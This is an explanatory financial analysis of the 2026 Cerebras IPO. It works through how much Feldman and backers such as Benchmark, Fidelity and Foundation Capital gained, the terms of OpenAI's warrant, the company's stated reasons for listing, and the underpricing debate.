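
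The timing of the gain supports the other view. At the $36.23 that private investors paid in September 2025, the same 10.1 million shares would have been worth about $370 million. About 88% of their first-day value came in the next eight months, after a decade of work. The OpenAI contract, which was the company's achievement, accounts for part of the increase. But the price also rose 68% between the evening of 13 May and the next day's close, although nothing about the business had changed.

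"Windfall" is a fair word for that last jump, which added about $1.3 billion to the value of Feldman's stake. He could not sell any shares at the time, and most of the gain had disappeared by 25 June, when the lock-up terms first allowed him to sell. By 30 November the shares were only 12% above the $89.02 that private investors had paid in February.

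## What Benchmark, Fidelity and the other backers gained

Five outside investors each held a larger stake in Cerebras than Feldman did. Three of them, the venture capital firms Benchmark, Foundation Capital and Eclipse, jointly led the company's first funding round, according to Bloomberg Law's *Benchmark, Eclipse Reap Billions in Returns From Cerebras IPO* (2026). The round raised $25 million in 2016, according to *Cerebras IPO makes billions for Benchmark* (2026). Alpha Wave Global, which buys both private and listed shares, invested in 2019. Fidelity, best known for its mutual funds, bought all of its stock in the eight months before the IPO but still held the largest stake.

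### Dollars, multiples and years

Investors measure how well an investment did in three ways. The gain is the value of the holding minus its cost, in dollars. The investment multiple is the value divided by the cost. The annual rate of return is the constant yearly growth rate that would have turned the investor's payments into the final value, counting each payment from the day it was made.

Benchmark told Bloomberg that it had invested $268 million in total. *Cerebras IPO returned billions to early VCs* (Chernova, 2026) put Foundation's cost at $36.8 million and Eclipse's at $145.4 million. In the prospectus, Cerebras listed two purchases by Fidelity funds: 19,319,724 shares for $700 million in autumn 2025 and 1,123,398 shares for $100 million early in 2026. Together they exactly equal Fidelity's whole stake, so its total cost was $800 million.

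| At the offer price of $185 | Cost | Value | Gain | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | $268 million | $3.26 billion | $2.99 billion | 12 |
| Fidelity | $800 million | $3.78 billion | $2.98 billion | 4.7 |
| Foundation Capital | $36.8 million | $2.83 billion | $2.79 billion | 77 |
| Eclipse | $145.4 million | $2.49 billion | $2.35 billion | 17 |

Benchmark, Fidelity and Foundation gained about the same amount in dollars, but their multiples are very different because Fidelity invested nearly 22 times as much as Foundation.

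Eclipse's multiple is the least certain of the four. The Information could not establish how much Eclipse had paid and guessed hundreds of millions of dollars. Chernova's figure is more exact and falls at the low end of that range. If Eclipse had paid $300 million, its multiple would be 8 instead of 17.

### Why Benchmark's multiple was so much lower than Foundation's

Benchmark's return of 12 times its money is an average across three very different investments, each made through a different fund. The prospectus shows which shares each fund held and the price of the two recent purchases. Subtracting those purchases from the $268 million Benchmark invested in total leaves about $18 million for everything it bought earlier.

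| Benchmark fund | When it bought | Cost | Shares | Value at $185 | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund VIII | 2016 onwards | about $18 million | 14,385,347 | $2.66 billion | about 148 |
| Fund IX | Autumn 2025 | $25 million | 689,990 | $128 million | 5.1 |
| AI Infrastructure funds | Early 2026 | $225 million | 2,527,646 | $468 million | 2.1 |
| **Total** | | **$268 million** | **17,602,983** | **$3.26 billion** | **12** |

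Benchmark put in about 93% of its money during the last eight months, and that money produced less than 12% of its gain. It paid an average of about $1.25 each for its early shares, while Foundation paid an average of about $2.40, partly because Foundation also invested in 2018, when the price was about $16. Benchmark's early money therefore returned more per dollar than Foundation's, but its late purchases pulled its overall multiple far below Foundation's 77.

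That doesn't make the late purchases a mistake, since they added $345 million to the gain at the offer price. They were also made mostly for different investors. Benchmark set up the AI Infrastructure funds specifically for the 2026 round, according to Blogshop's *Benchmark Raises $225M In Special Funds To Double Down On Cerebras*. Much of the firm's $268 million came from its own partners through a special vehicle, according to Axios' *Cerebras success could lead to IPO wave* (2026). An institution that had invested only in Fund VIII shared in the return of 148 times, before fees, but not in the return of 2.1 times.

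### A rate of return for Benchmark

The dates of Benchmark's early payments are not public, so its exact annual return can't be calculated, but it is possible to find a minimum. An earlier payment date means that the money took longer to grow, which lowers the rate. The minimum therefore comes from assuming the earliest possible dates: 1 January 2016 for the $18 million, 1 September 2025 for the $25 million and 1 January 2026 for the $225 million. In millions of dollars, the annual rate *r* then has to satisfy

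18(1 + *r*)^10.36 + 25(1 + *r*)^0.70 + 225(1 + *r*)^0.36 = 3,257

where each exponent is the number of years from the payment to 14 May 2026. The answer is about 64% a year, and Benchmark's true rate was at least that.

The same method gives Foundation a minimum annual rate of 52%. Both firms probably did better, since some of their early money went in after 2016. If each had invested half of its early money in mid-2016 and half at the end of 2018, the rates would be about 76% for Benchmark and 62% for Foundation. Benchmark has the higher rate on either assumption, although its multiple was less than a sixth of Foundation's. Money invested a few months before an IPO sharply lowers the multiple but barely affects the annual rate, because it is invested for such a short time.

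The annual rate is much less useful for a short investment. Fidelity's main purchase grew to 5.1 times its original value in about seven and a half months, which is roughly 1,300% a year. No one could have sustained that rate for a full year, so the multiple is the better guide for Fidelity.

### One price for every stake

Some lists of the winners, published after the first day of trading, put Benchmark's stake at $5.5 billion, Foundation's at $4.8 billion, Fidelity's at $3.8 billion and Eclipse's at $2.5 billion. They valued Benchmark's and Foundation's stakes at the first-day closing price, but Fidelity's and Eclipse's at the offer price, which was 41% lower.

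The mixture ranks Fidelity third, although it was first by a wide margin. It also makes Eclipse's stake look about half the size of Foundation's, when it was 88% as large. The table uses share counts from the prospectus and the 30 November closing price from EconoTimes' *Cerebras Systems Rises 5.65% Yet Closes Below Daily EMAs* (2026).

| | Shares | Offer price ($185) | First-day close ($311.07) | 30 November close ($99.56) |
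|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 20,443,122 | $3.78 billion | $6.36 billion | $2.04 billion |
| Benchmark | 17,602,983 | $3.26 billion | $5.48 billion | $1.75 billion |
| Foundation Capital | 15,302,343 | $2.83 billion | $4.76 billion | $1.52 billion |
| Eclipse | 13,466,197 | $2.49 billion | $4.19 billion | $1.34 billion |
| Alpha Wave | 12,074,647 | $2.23 billion | $3.76 billion | $1.20 billion |

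The last column shows what the May holdings would have been worth if every holder had kept all its shares, but the venture firms had already transferred a good part of theirs by then.

The multiples also depend on which share price is used. Benchmark's is 12 at the offer price, 20 at the first-day close and 6.5 at the end of November. Foundation's is 77, 129 and 41 at the same prices. Most published multiples use the offer price, which large investors did at least pay for 34.5 million shares.

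### What each round paid

How much an investor gained depended mostly on which funding round it bought in. The Information reported approximate prices for the 2018, 2019 and 2021 rounds, some of them from the data company PitchBook. The prospectus lists exact prices from 2024 on.

| Round | Price per share | Multiple at $185 | Multiple at $99.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about $16 | 12 | 6.2 |
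| 2019 | just over $18 | 10 | 5.5 |
| 2021 | just under $28 | 6.6 | 3.6 |
| 2024 (Series F-1) | $14.66 | 12.6 | 6.8 |
| September to October 2025 (Series G) | $36.23 | 5.1 | 2.7 |
| January to February 2026 (Series H) | $89.02 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| IPO, May 2026 | $185 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

In 2024 Cerebras sold shares for about half the price investors had paid in 2021. Those who bought in 2024 made a slightly higher multiple on their money than those who invested in 2018, and waited about six years less.

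### Fidelity's purchase at $36

Benchmark is a venture capital firm, while Fidelity runs mutual funds. A venture fund typically ties up its investors' money for ten years or more and is usually closed to ordinary savers. A mutual fund is open to the public, values its holdings every trading day and has to pay out any saver who wants to leave. American rules therefore allow it to keep no more than 15% of its assets in things it can't sell quickly, such as shares in a private company. Mutual funds that buy private shares usually do so when the company is close to listing.

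The prospectus names 40 Fidelity funds and accounts that held Cerebras shares, and only one of them is a venture fund, with about 1% of the total. Fidelity Contrafund, a large American stock fund, had 3.1 million shares, worth $582 million at the offer price. The gain belongs to the savers in these funds, each of whom gets a very small part of it. Fidelity itself mainly earns a yearly fee on the money it manages, whereas a venture firm also keeps part of the profit.

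Fidelity supplied nearly two thirds of the $1.1 billion that Cerebras raised in the autumn of 2025. Cerebras was then a year into its stalled first attempt to list and did not sign the OpenAI contract until December. Fidelity got a low price in return for taking those risks.

With hindsight, the round was very expensive for the company and its existing owners. Cerebras sold 30.4 million shares in it for about a fifth of what it raised from the 30 million in the basic IPO offering. Some employees also missed out, because in December 2025 the company bought back 2.2 million shares from staff at the same $36.23, paying $78.1 million for stock that was worth $399 million at the offer price five months later.

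Fidelity paid an average of $39.13 a share, including the shares it bought in 2026. At the 30 November close, its stake was worth 2.5 times what it had paid, a gain of about $1.2 billion. The shares would have had to fall another 61% before Fidelity lost money.

### Tiger Global's round at $89

Tiger Global, a New York investment firm, led the next round. Cerebras said it was worth about $23 billion after the round, up from $8.1 billion in the autumn. The other investors included Benchmark, Fidelity, Alpha Wave and AMD, the chip company where Feldman used to work.

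The valuation had nearly tripled in about four months, but the share price, which determined how much existing shareholders gained, had risen only 2.5 times. Dividing each valuation by the share price gives about 224 million shares in the autumn and 258 million in February. The new round created 11.4 million of the extra shares, and OpenAI's warrant, issued in December, probably accounts for most of the rest.

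Tiger Global's stake was below 5%, the level at which Cerebras had to name a shareholder in its prospectus. Benchmark, Fidelity and Alpha Wave together bought $425 million of the round, which leaves at most $589 million, or about 6.6 million shares, for Tiger Global and all the other participants.

These buyers doubled their money at the offer price and had 3.5 times their cost at the first-day close. Nearly all of that gain had disappeared by the low of 6 November, when the shares traded around a dollar above what Tiger Global had paid.

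At the 30 November close, Tiger Global's paper gain was at most about $70 million, unless it also held older shares. BNN Bloomberg's *Cerebras shares surge 26% on Nvidia partnership* (2026) reported a jump of about 26% the next day. After that, the shares bought at $89.02 were up about 41%, and those Fidelity bought at $36.23 were worth almost 3.5 times their cost.

The two purchases were only about four months apart. By February the OpenAI contract was public, so Tiger Global took less risk than Fidelity and paid a higher price. It still did far better than IPO buyers, who were down 46% at the end of November.

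### Alpha Wave

Alpha Wave invested in at least five rounds, and its total cost is only partly known. It paid $45 million in September 2024, another $45 million a year later and $100 million early in 2026, for a total of 5.4 million shares. It presumably bought its other 6.6 million shares in the 2019 and 2021 rounds at $18 to $28 each, which would have cost $120 million to $186 million. Its total cost would then be $310 million to $376 million, and its shares would have been worth about 6 or 7 times that at the offer price.

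Alpha Wave's best purchase was the 3.07 million shares it bought for $14.66 each in September 2024, the month Cerebras first filed to go public. They were worth $568 million at the offer price. Two thirds of Alpha Wave's stake belongs to a fund it runs jointly with Lunate, an investment manager in Abu Dhabi. Abu Dhabi therefore had a link to one of Cerebras's largest shareholders as well as to its largest customers.

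### OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman

OpenAI became a part-owner without investing in any of these rounds. Its warrant covers 33.4 million non-voting shares and would cost $334 to exercise in full. At the offer price, those shares were worth $6.2 billion. Calculating a return multiple on the $334 would make no sense, because the warrant is in effect a discount.

| Condition | Shares | Value at $185 | Value at $99.56 |
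|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras receives OpenAI's $1 billion loan (January 2026) | 4,459,337 | $825 million | $444 million |
| Average market value over 30 days passes $40 billion, or OpenAI makes certain payments | 5,574,171 | $1.03 billion | $555 million |
| Cerebras delivers computing capacity on agreed dates, up to 2,000 megawatts | 23,411,518 | $4.33 billion | $2.33 billion |

The Information valued OpenAI's stake at roughly $1.8 billion at the offer price, counting only the portion likely to vest. The loan and market-value portions total $1.86 billion, close to that estimate.

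OpenAI has almost certainly earned the shares that depend on market value. With about 223 million shares outstanding, the test required an average price of about $180. The shares closed at $311.07 on the first day and were still around $224 on 23 June, so the average over the first 30 days must have been well above $180. The condition only has to be met once, so the later fall in the price does not cancel it. At the end of November, the 10 million shares in these two portions were worth about $1 billion, and OpenAI could buy them for $100.

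The warrant expires in December 2035, or sooner if OpenAI no longer has any purchase commitments or payments due under the contract. If that happens, OpenAI has five business days to exercise it.

Two of OpenAI's founders also own Cerebras shares personally. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had roughly 89,000 and Greg Brockman roughly 77,000 in late 2025, according to court filings cited by The Information. Their stakes were worth about $16 million and $14 million at the offer price, and about $9 million and $8 million at the end of November. OpenAI's founders once considered merging with Cerebras. The contract they later signed with Cerebras raised the value of their own shares, which is a conflict of interest, although Altman owned only about 0.04% of the company.

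### How the gains reach investors

When a venture firm is described as making $3 billion, most of that money goes to the investors in its funds. Each fund is a partnership. Its limited partners, such as pension funds and university endowments, supply most of the money. The firm, as general partner, chooses the investments in return for a yearly fee and a share of the profit, called carried interest, which is often 20%. After a company lists, the fund can sell its shares and pay out cash, or it can make a distribution in kind, giving the shares to the partners and letting each decide when to sell.

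All three early backers distributed shares as the lock-up released them in stages. Cerebras published a detailed report of one distribution by Foundation on 21 August. Foundation's funds distributed 1,224,187 shares, worth about $244 million at that day's prices. These shares made up 8% of Foundation's original stake and were worth 6.6 times its total investment in Cerebras.

The report also shows that Foundation's general partners received 306,087 of the shares, or 25%, and passed them on to their members the same day. That is more than the usual 20%, either because Foundation takes a larger share of profits or because its partners had also invested their own money. If every distribution follows the same split, about $700 million of Foundation's $2.79 billion gain at the offer price would go to the people who run the firm and about $2.1 billion to its outside investors.

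Eclipse and Benchmark made similar distributions in the same week, according to reports published by Cerebras for Eclipse and for Benchmark.

| | Stake in May | Distribution in August | Shares left afterwards | Part of the May stake gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eclipse | 13,466,197 | 902,235 on 19 August | 8,295,180 | 38% |
| Foundation Capital | 15,302,343 | 1,224,187 on 21 August | 10,252,572 | 33% |
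| Benchmark | 17,602,983 | 963,818 on 24 August | 12,079,011 | 31% |

The shares Benchmark no longer held include some it had distributed earlier and possibly some it had sold. Benchmark's *Schedule 13G* (2026), a report that large shareholders must file, shows that Fund VIII had parted with exactly 15% of its shares by 30 June, five days after the first lock-up release for outside investors. By 24 August the fund had parted with 38%, about as much as the lock-up had released by then.

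On 14 May, Benchmark adopted the plan for its August distribution, so the timing, like that of Feldman's sale, reveals little. In late August, Benchmark reported that Fund IX and the AI Infrastructure funds, which held its more recent purchases, still had all their shares.

Eric Vishria, the Benchmark partner on the Cerebras board, received 110,950 shares in a distribution on 17 August. Entities he controls sold 68,268 shares for $15 million to $17 million, at average prices between about $224 and $250. Filings Track's *Cerebras Systems Inc. Director Eric Vishria net acquired ~78,000 shares* (2026) reports these details, but its figures give a net increase of about 43,000 shares, not the 78,000 in the headline.

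Foundation's Steve Vassallo, also a director, sold 50,000 shares on 14 August for $10.9 million and kept 49,599 in his own name (Wallace, 2026, *Steven Vassallo Sells 50,000 Shares of Cerebras Systems (NASDAQ:CBRS) Stock*). Lior Susan, who runs Eclipse, received 93,202 shares on 19 August, directly and through a family vehicle, and afterwards held about 452,000. The prospectus had listed only the Eclipse funds' shares for him, so most of the 452,000 must have come from earlier distributions that he had not sold.

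A limited partner's realised gain also depends on when it sells. A pension fund that sold its Foundation shares on 21 August got about $199 each, compared with Foundation's average cost of $2.40. A fund that kept them until 30 November had shares worth half as much, still about 41 times the original cost.

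## Why Feldman said the company went public

On the day of the listing, Feldman told CNBC's *Squawk Box* that Cerebras had become large and mature enough to justify going public, according to JBizNews. "This market opportunity is enormous," he said, adding that it was still in its "very early innings". Lahiri (2026), in *Cerebras CEO warns US chip manufacturing catch-up may take 15 years*, reported that he also described the listing that day as a key step in scaling the business.

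Feldman gave more specific reasons a week later in a podcast interview, No Priors' *The Story Behind Cerebras’ $63 Billion IPO* (2026). He said going public was above all a chance "to graduate from corporate adolescence to corporate adulthood". He also said that a listing makes capital a little cheaper, and that large American companies like to do business with other public companies because they can see audited accounts. Cerebras could also offer investors something new, a company with all its revenue from AI.

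His remarks amount to an argument with three premises:

1. Customers want more AI computing than the industry can supply.
2. Cerebras needs more money to supply it than private investors would provide on good terms.
3. The company is mature enough for the scrutiny that comes with a listing.

Even if all three premises are true, they explain why a company would list at some point, but give little support to the conclusion that Cerebras should list now, in May 2026.

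### Demand that is "not speculative"

Feldman told Nolan and Goldman that demand for inference chips was not speculative. He contrasted it with *Field of Dreams*, in which a farmer builds a baseball field in the hope that people will come. He said OpenAI and its rival Anthropic have "vastly more demand for their offering than they have compute to make it".

He expanded on this in an interview that 虎嗅网's *Cerebras完成史上最大半导体IPO CEO谈AI基础设施真实需求与供应链挑战* (2026) summarises in Chinese. He argued that companies in past bubbles built infrastructure before anyone needed it, whereas AI construction is running behind demand and suppliers across the industry have long lists of unfilled orders.

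Feldman told the No Priors podcast that Cerebras built a very fast machine and "for a long time nobody cared". The company sold perhaps a dozen of the first generation and about 300 of the second. He said this changed in 2025, when AI models became useful enough for people to use every day and slow answers became a nuisance.

Cerebras' order book supports his explanation. The company had $25 billion to $26 billion of contracted work in early December, according to EconoTimes' *Cerebras’ May IPO Raised More Than $5.5 Billion at $185 a Share* (2026). At its third-quarter pace of $210.8 million in revenue, Cerebras would need about 30 years to complete that work, yet it is due to deliver OpenAI's first 750 megawatts by the end of 2028. Its immediate problem is clearly a lack of capacity.

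Cerebras may not collect revenue on all of its signed orders. The OpenAI contract probably makes up most of the total, and Cerebras could lose some or all of that contract if it delivers late. Because of OpenAI's warrant, Cerebras is also in effect paying for part of this demand with its own stock.

Feldman sees the OpenAI order as an advantage, because a supplier has to serve one very large customer well before it can win others. He told Garfinkle that people had made the same complaint about G42, the Abu Dhabi group that was once his main customer, and that the work for G42 had prepared Cerebras to move quickly. The deals with Microsoft and Nvidia later in 2026 give this view some support, but they don't yet show that Cerebras could easily replace OpenAI.

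His estimate of the eventual market is much weaker evidence. Feldman admitted to Garfinkle that no one knows how big it is, then roughly calculated that 47 million software engineers, each using $100,000 of AI output a year, would spend nearly $5 trillion. That result depends heavily on the $100,000 figure, which is more than many engineers earn. At $10,000 each, the total would be $470 billion.

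Feldman gave one real example of growth, telling No Priors that spending on AI output in Cerebras's own engineering department had risen from under $1,000 to $25,000 or $30,000 in eight months. He didn't say whether these amounts were per engineer or what period each covered, so they show how fast spending was rising but not how much the department spent in total.

### Private money and its price

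Cerebras could evidently raise money without going public. It raised $2.1 billion from private investors in the six months before February 2026 and borrowed another $1 billion from OpenAI. Feldman told Investment Reports that the September round took only a few weeks.

But Cerebras needed a lot more than $2.1 billion. Its June margin forecast implied that direct costs would take up about 63% of revenue. If the OpenAI work earns a similar margin, a $20 billion contract will cost about $12.6 billion to fulfil. OpenAI's payments will cover much of that over time, but Cerebras has to buy wafers and equip data centres before it can charge for using them. The $6.2 billion or so that it kept from the IPO would cover about half of the $12.6 billion.

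Private investors might also have supplied that much, but for a larger share of the company. When a company sells shares, its cost of capital is roughly how much of the company the existing owners give up for each dollar raised. For each $1 billion it raised, Cerebras had to issue 27.6 million shares at the September 2025 price, 11.2 million at the February 2026 price and only 5.4 million at the IPO price.

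Feldman said that very few companies could raise money privately on public-market terms. He named OpenAI, Anthropic and the data software company Databricks, but not Cerebras. Cerebras's share prices support his claim, since IPO investors paid more than twice as much per share as private investors had three months earlier.

However, much of that saving came from selling in May. At the 30 November price, raising $1 billion would have taken 10 million shares, nearly as many as in February. Feldman's claim that a listing lowers the cost of capital "a little bit" fits the November price better than the IPO price.

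Money also can't remove every limit on supply. Feldman told No Priors that Cerebras was trying to increase manufacturing tenfold in 2026, and that its manufacturing partner first had to find power, a building, more production lines and test equipment. In the interview summarised by 虎嗅网, he called fab capacity the industry's tightest bottleneck and said local opposition was blocking about 40% of approved data centres. Cerebras doesn't need the separate high-speed memory that most AI chips use, which is also scarce, but it still depends on TSMC for its wafers.

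### Was Cerebras ready for scrutiny?

Cerebras was large and established enough to go public, with $510 million of revenue, a third-generation product and ten years of history, but its accounting was less mature. It disclosed material weaknesses in its financial controls for both 2024 and 2025, according to MicroVentures, an investment platform that analysed the filing. A material weakness is a flaw in a company's procedures serious enough that a large error in its accounts could go unnoticed. Young companies often report one, and it isn't evidence of wrongdoing, but it is in tension with Feldman's point about the credibility of audited books. Investors also had a particular reason to care, because his 2007 guilty plea concerned an earlier employer's accounting controls.

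Cerebras had begun to fix the problem before it went public. Going public pressures a company to finish such work, so Feldman's comparison to graduating into adulthood may describe the effect of the listing better than the state of the company before it.

Feldman's claim that large companies prefer public suppliers is plausible, but Cerebras won its biggest contract while it was still private. OpenAI signed that contract in December 2025, just after Cerebras had withdrawn its first IPO. Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud company, signed a binding outline agreement in March 2026 to put Cerebras machines in its own data centres, according to Quartz (2026). The listing may have helped with Microsoft and Nvidia, which came later, but by then Cerebras also had OpenAI as a reference.

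Karl Alomar, of the investment firm M13, had a different concern about the company's maturity, telling Garfinkle that the main challenge was "execution at scale." He said Cerebras still had to show that it could manufacture in volume, deliver on time and support several large customers as well as Nvidia does. The results since May don't settle whether it can. Revenue barely changed between the second and third quarters, which is hard to reconcile with a tenfold increase in manufacturing unless most of the new machines were not yet generating revenue.

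### What Feldman said in October 2025

On 5 October 2025, seven months before the listing, Feldman wrote on LinkedIn about why Cerebras had withdrawn its first filing two days earlier, and admitted that the company had been wrong not to give its reasons, according to Newsio's *Cerebras CEO explains IPO withdrawal, says it still intends to go public* (2025). He wrote that the business had "improved in meaningful ways" and that the company wanted to file again with new accounts, an updated strategy and the names of its new investors.

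In an official statement published by SiliconANGLE, Cerebras called the old filing "stale" and the withdrawal "an administrative step" that would not affect the planned timing of the IPO.

Cerebras did need to write a new filing. It had not updated the old one for a year, and over that time the company had moved from mainly selling machines towards renting out computing power. Alvaro Filpo, whose firm Fabrica Ventures invested in 2022, said in Morningstar's *Cerebras sees blockbuster demand, setting stage for US AI IPO frenzy* that the original approach had been wrong because the machines were expensive. But a company can normally update a filing by amending it, as Cerebras did twice in May 2026, so the outdated filing doesn't fully explain why the company stopped the process.

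The private round better explains why Cerebras withdrew its first IPO. That IPO would have raised an estimated $800 million, according to Renaissance Capital's *AI-focused chip developer Cerebras Systems withdraws estimated $800 million IPO* (2025). Cerebras had just raised $1.1 billion privately, and Feldman told Investment Reports that the money would let the company keep growing while it prepared for public markets. The company had no urgent need for cash and could wait for a better time to go public.

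Feldman may have had another reason, which he could hardly have made public at the time. He told No Priors that OpenAI had become interested in fast inference around the middle of summer 2025, and that trials followed. The two companies signed a preliminary agreement the night before Thanksgiving and the full contract on 24 December. If the trials were already going well in early October, he could reasonably have expected a later IPO to be much larger. This is inferred from the dates, but it is consistent with the IPO in May, which raised eight times the amount estimated for the first attempt.

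In May 2026 Garfinkle asked Feldman what had changed since 2024. "We're a stronger company," he replied, with bigger customers, more deployments, more mature technology and a better plan for future products. In October he had given the company's improvement as a reason to wait. The two accounts are consistent if he was waiting for a large customer from outside Abu Dhabi. Most of the improvement was still in contracts, though, and the company's 2025 revenue came mainly from Abu Dhabi.

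### Why May 2026?

Nick Smith, an analyst at the IPO research firm Renaissance Capital, gave a less flattering explanation for the timing. He told Morningstar that the AI business "can turn on a dime", which could explain why Cerebras was "getting out while the going is good". He said it was also getting ahead of bigger names that might overshadow it. SpaceX, which had bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI, was expected to list within weeks, and OpenAI and Anthropic might follow later in the year.

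Feldman's own account is closer to that of Smith, an outside analyst, than it first appears. Feldman told No Priors that Cerebras would be the first and only "AI pure play" on the market "for a period of time". A company that attracts investors because they have few alternatives should sell its shares before the alternatives arrive, so Feldman, as the seller, was describing the same opportunity as Smith.

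The claim to be the only one was somewhat exaggerated, since CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia processors for AI work, had been listed since March 2025. JBizNews's description of Cerebras as the first major listing of a pure AI *chip* company is easier to defend.

Executives are supposed to sell new shares when the price is high, because that dilutes existing owners less, so Smith's explanation isn't really an objection from the company's point of view. It matters more to buyers, who had reason to ask why the seller liked the price.

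Early investors and employees also needed a way to sell their shares. No existing shareholder sold in the IPO, but the listing created a market where they could sell later. Benchmark, Foundation Capital and Eclipse had been waiting since 2016, and many staff awards would pay nothing until the company listed.

Feldman played down the need to pay investors and staff as a reason for going public, saying companies could do this in other ways, such as the private sales Cerebras had allowed. He also pointed out that the usual four-year schedule for staff options dates from a time when companies went public in about four years, while Cerebras took ten.

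The investors' behaviour suggests that the chance to sell did matter. Around the time of the listing, Benchmark partner Eric Vishria told Morningstar that the firm planned to hold its shares after the lock-up. Yet its plan for the August distribution dates from 14 May itself. Distributing shares isn't selling them, so the plan doesn't strictly contradict Vishria's statement, but it does let the recipients sell.

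### The approaches from Arm and SoftBank

Cerebras may have had an alternative to listing. Bloomberg reported in May that Arm and SoftBank had explored buying the company before the IPO, according to JBizNews, and Cerebras declined to comment. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, owns most of Arm, which designs the basic layout of processors that other companies build.

A sale would have given investors and employees cash immediately, or shares in a larger company that they could sell more easily. It would also have met Cerebras's need for capital, since SoftBank routinely invests billions of dollars. But Cerebras would have lost its independence, and Feldman, who describes himself as a "professional David" competing against Goliaths, would have been working for a larger company.

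A foreign takeover would probably also have needed a national security review. The previous review, of G42's much smaller stake, had delayed the first IPO attempt for months.

A company can explore a purchase without making an offer, and no price is known. A buyer would have had to pay about $56 billion to match Cerebras's fully diluted value at the IPO price. The interest in buying Cerebras supports Feldman's claim that it was valuable to others and weakens the idea that it needed the stock market to grow.

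### What the money was for

Cerebras said in its filing that it would use part of the IPO money to pay the tax due on employees' stock awards. In exchange, it withheld some of their shares, including Feldman's shares worth $19.8 million at the offer price. In effect, Cerebras used this part of new investors' money to buy back stock from its staff rather than to build chips or data centres. The staff would otherwise have had to sell shares or find the cash themselves.

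The change in Cerebras's business since the listing makes the argument for growth capital more convincing. Customers who buy a machine pay at about the time it arrives, but those who rent computing power pay over months or years, so Cerebras has to buy the equipment first. Cloud and other services made up 30% of revenue in 2025 and 67% in the third quarter of 2026. A company moving that quickly from sales to rentals needs much more cash, even when its total revenue is growing slowly.

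The IPO paid for a larger version of a plan that private investors had already started to fund. After its private funding round in September 2025, Cerebras said it would add US data centres and speed up its chip and packaging design, according to SiliconANGLE. It was building about six American sites at the time.

### The $4 billion that Cerebras did not receive

If the purpose was to raise money cheaply, selling at $185 looks like a failure on the day, because the shares closed $126.07 higher. The difference was about $3.8 billion on the 30 million shares in the basic offering, and $4.35 billion on all 34.5 million, including the underwriters' extra shares. That is more than two thirds of what the IPO raised.

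The existing owners bore the cost. If Cerebras had received another $4.35 billion, each of its roughly 223 million shares would have had about $19.50 more cash behind it, or nearly $200 million for Feldman's stake.

Economists call this underpricing, and it is a normal feature of IPOs, though rarely so large. They have several explanations for it.

Banks need large investors to reveal how much they would pay. An investor who admits to liking the shares pushes up the price, so the bank has to leave some profit as payment for that information. The bank therefore raises the offer price when demand is strong, but not all the way to what investors would pay. Cerebras fits this pattern well. The company and its banks set the price far above their first range and raised nearly 60% more than the original target, according to Bloomberg's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Climbs 68% After Year’s Biggest IPO*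 (2026). The shares then traded above the offer price.

**The winner's curse** helps explain why IPOs are discounted in general. Well-informed investors order heavily in good IPOs and avoid bad ones, so everyone else gets few shares in the good ones and plenty in the bad ones. These other investors will stay away unless IPOs are cheap on average. This can't explain much of the Cerebras discount, because the company had far more buyers than it needed.

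**The banks' interests.** The fees and other costs of the IPO came to just under 3% of the money raised. At that rate, the $4.35 billion shortfall cost the banks roughly $120 million at most, while the investors who received shares from them gained the full $4.35 billion on paper. Those investors are often regular clients who bring the banks other business. The Cerebras banks therefore had little to lose from a low price, but nothing shows that they held it down to benefit these clients.

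Founders may not mind a low price if they have just become much wealthier than they expected. At the middle of the first price range, Feldman's stake was worth $1.2 billion. Ten days later it was worth $3.16 billion. That gain would make it easier to overlook the missing $200 million.

The $4.35 billion is also a maximum, because Cerebras might not have found buyers for all 34.5 million shares at $311. That first-day price came from trading in a small part of the company's stock while nearly all the other holders were barred from selling. Feldman told Bloomberg that investors had ordered more than 25 times the shares on offer, according to Capital Brief. David Yakobovitch, an investor in the company, told Morningstar it was 20 times. At $185 a share, those figures imply orders of $111 billion to $139 billion, but investors in a popular IPO routinely ask for more shares than they want because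 they expect to get only a fraction.

The later share price reverses the result:

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Value of the 34.5 million IPO shares | Compared with the $6.38 billion raised | Shares needed to raise $6.38 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May, close | $311.07 | $10.73 billion | $4.35 billion more | 20.5 million |
| 29 September | $204.04 | $7.04 billion | $0.66 billion more | 31.3 million |
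| 30 November, close | $99.56 | $3.43 billion | $2.95 billion less | 64.1 million |
| 1 December, 10:40 am | $126.11 | $4.35 billion | $2.03 billion less | 50.6 million |

At the end of September, the IPO still looked slightly underpriced. By the end of November, the shares sold in it were worth nearly $3 billion less than buyers had paid, and Cerebras would have had to sell almost twice as many at that price to raise the same money. The fall had causes outside the company too, so it doesn't prove that the $185 IPO price was too high in May, but it makes it hard to argue that Cerebras gave up $4 billion by pricing the shares too low.

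Smith's explanation of why the IPO happened in May has held up better than Feldman's. Cerebras sold 34.5 million shares at a higher price than they traded for six months later, so the timing looks very good for the company. The owners who kept their shares also benefited from it.

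## What Feldman claimed about US chip manufacturing

On the day of the listing, Feldman also warned about how long the United States will need to rebuild its chip industry, reported as 15 years. The only traceable source for this is a one-paragraph summary of a report by Lahiri, probably written for the financial news site Benzinga. The trading app Pluang published the summary on 14 May under the label "pluang ai news", so software may have written it. The summary does not quote Feldman directly or mention CNBC. The remark probably comes from his appearance on CNBC that day, but the matching date is the only evidence for that.

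The headline reads that a US "catch-up may take 15 years", but the text gives a range of 10 to 15 years for "expanding advanced semiconductor manufacturing in the US", which it attributes to complex supply chains and infrastructure needs. The difference matters because a country can greatly expand its chip industry without catching up with anyone. No starting point is given, but 10 to 15 years from May 2026 would be between 2036 and 2041.

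Feldman also described AI computing in space as a future trend and another decade-long project. In both cases, he probably meant the decade as a rough idea of scale, not a worked-out forecast.

### Four meanings of "catching up"

| Meaning | What it would take | Fit with Feldman's remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Some production | Leading-edge chips from at least one fab on US soil | Poor |
| Enough production | US fabs able to meet US demand | Good |
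| An American leader | A US-owned company level with TSMC | Poor |
| A complete chain | Packaging, materials, tools and skilled staff at home, as well as fabs | Good |

Feldman can't have meant that the first advanced US-made chips were 10 to 15 years away. TSMC's first Arizona fab was already making chips for Apple in early 2025, according to TechPowerUp, and "expanding" implies that some manufacturing already existed.

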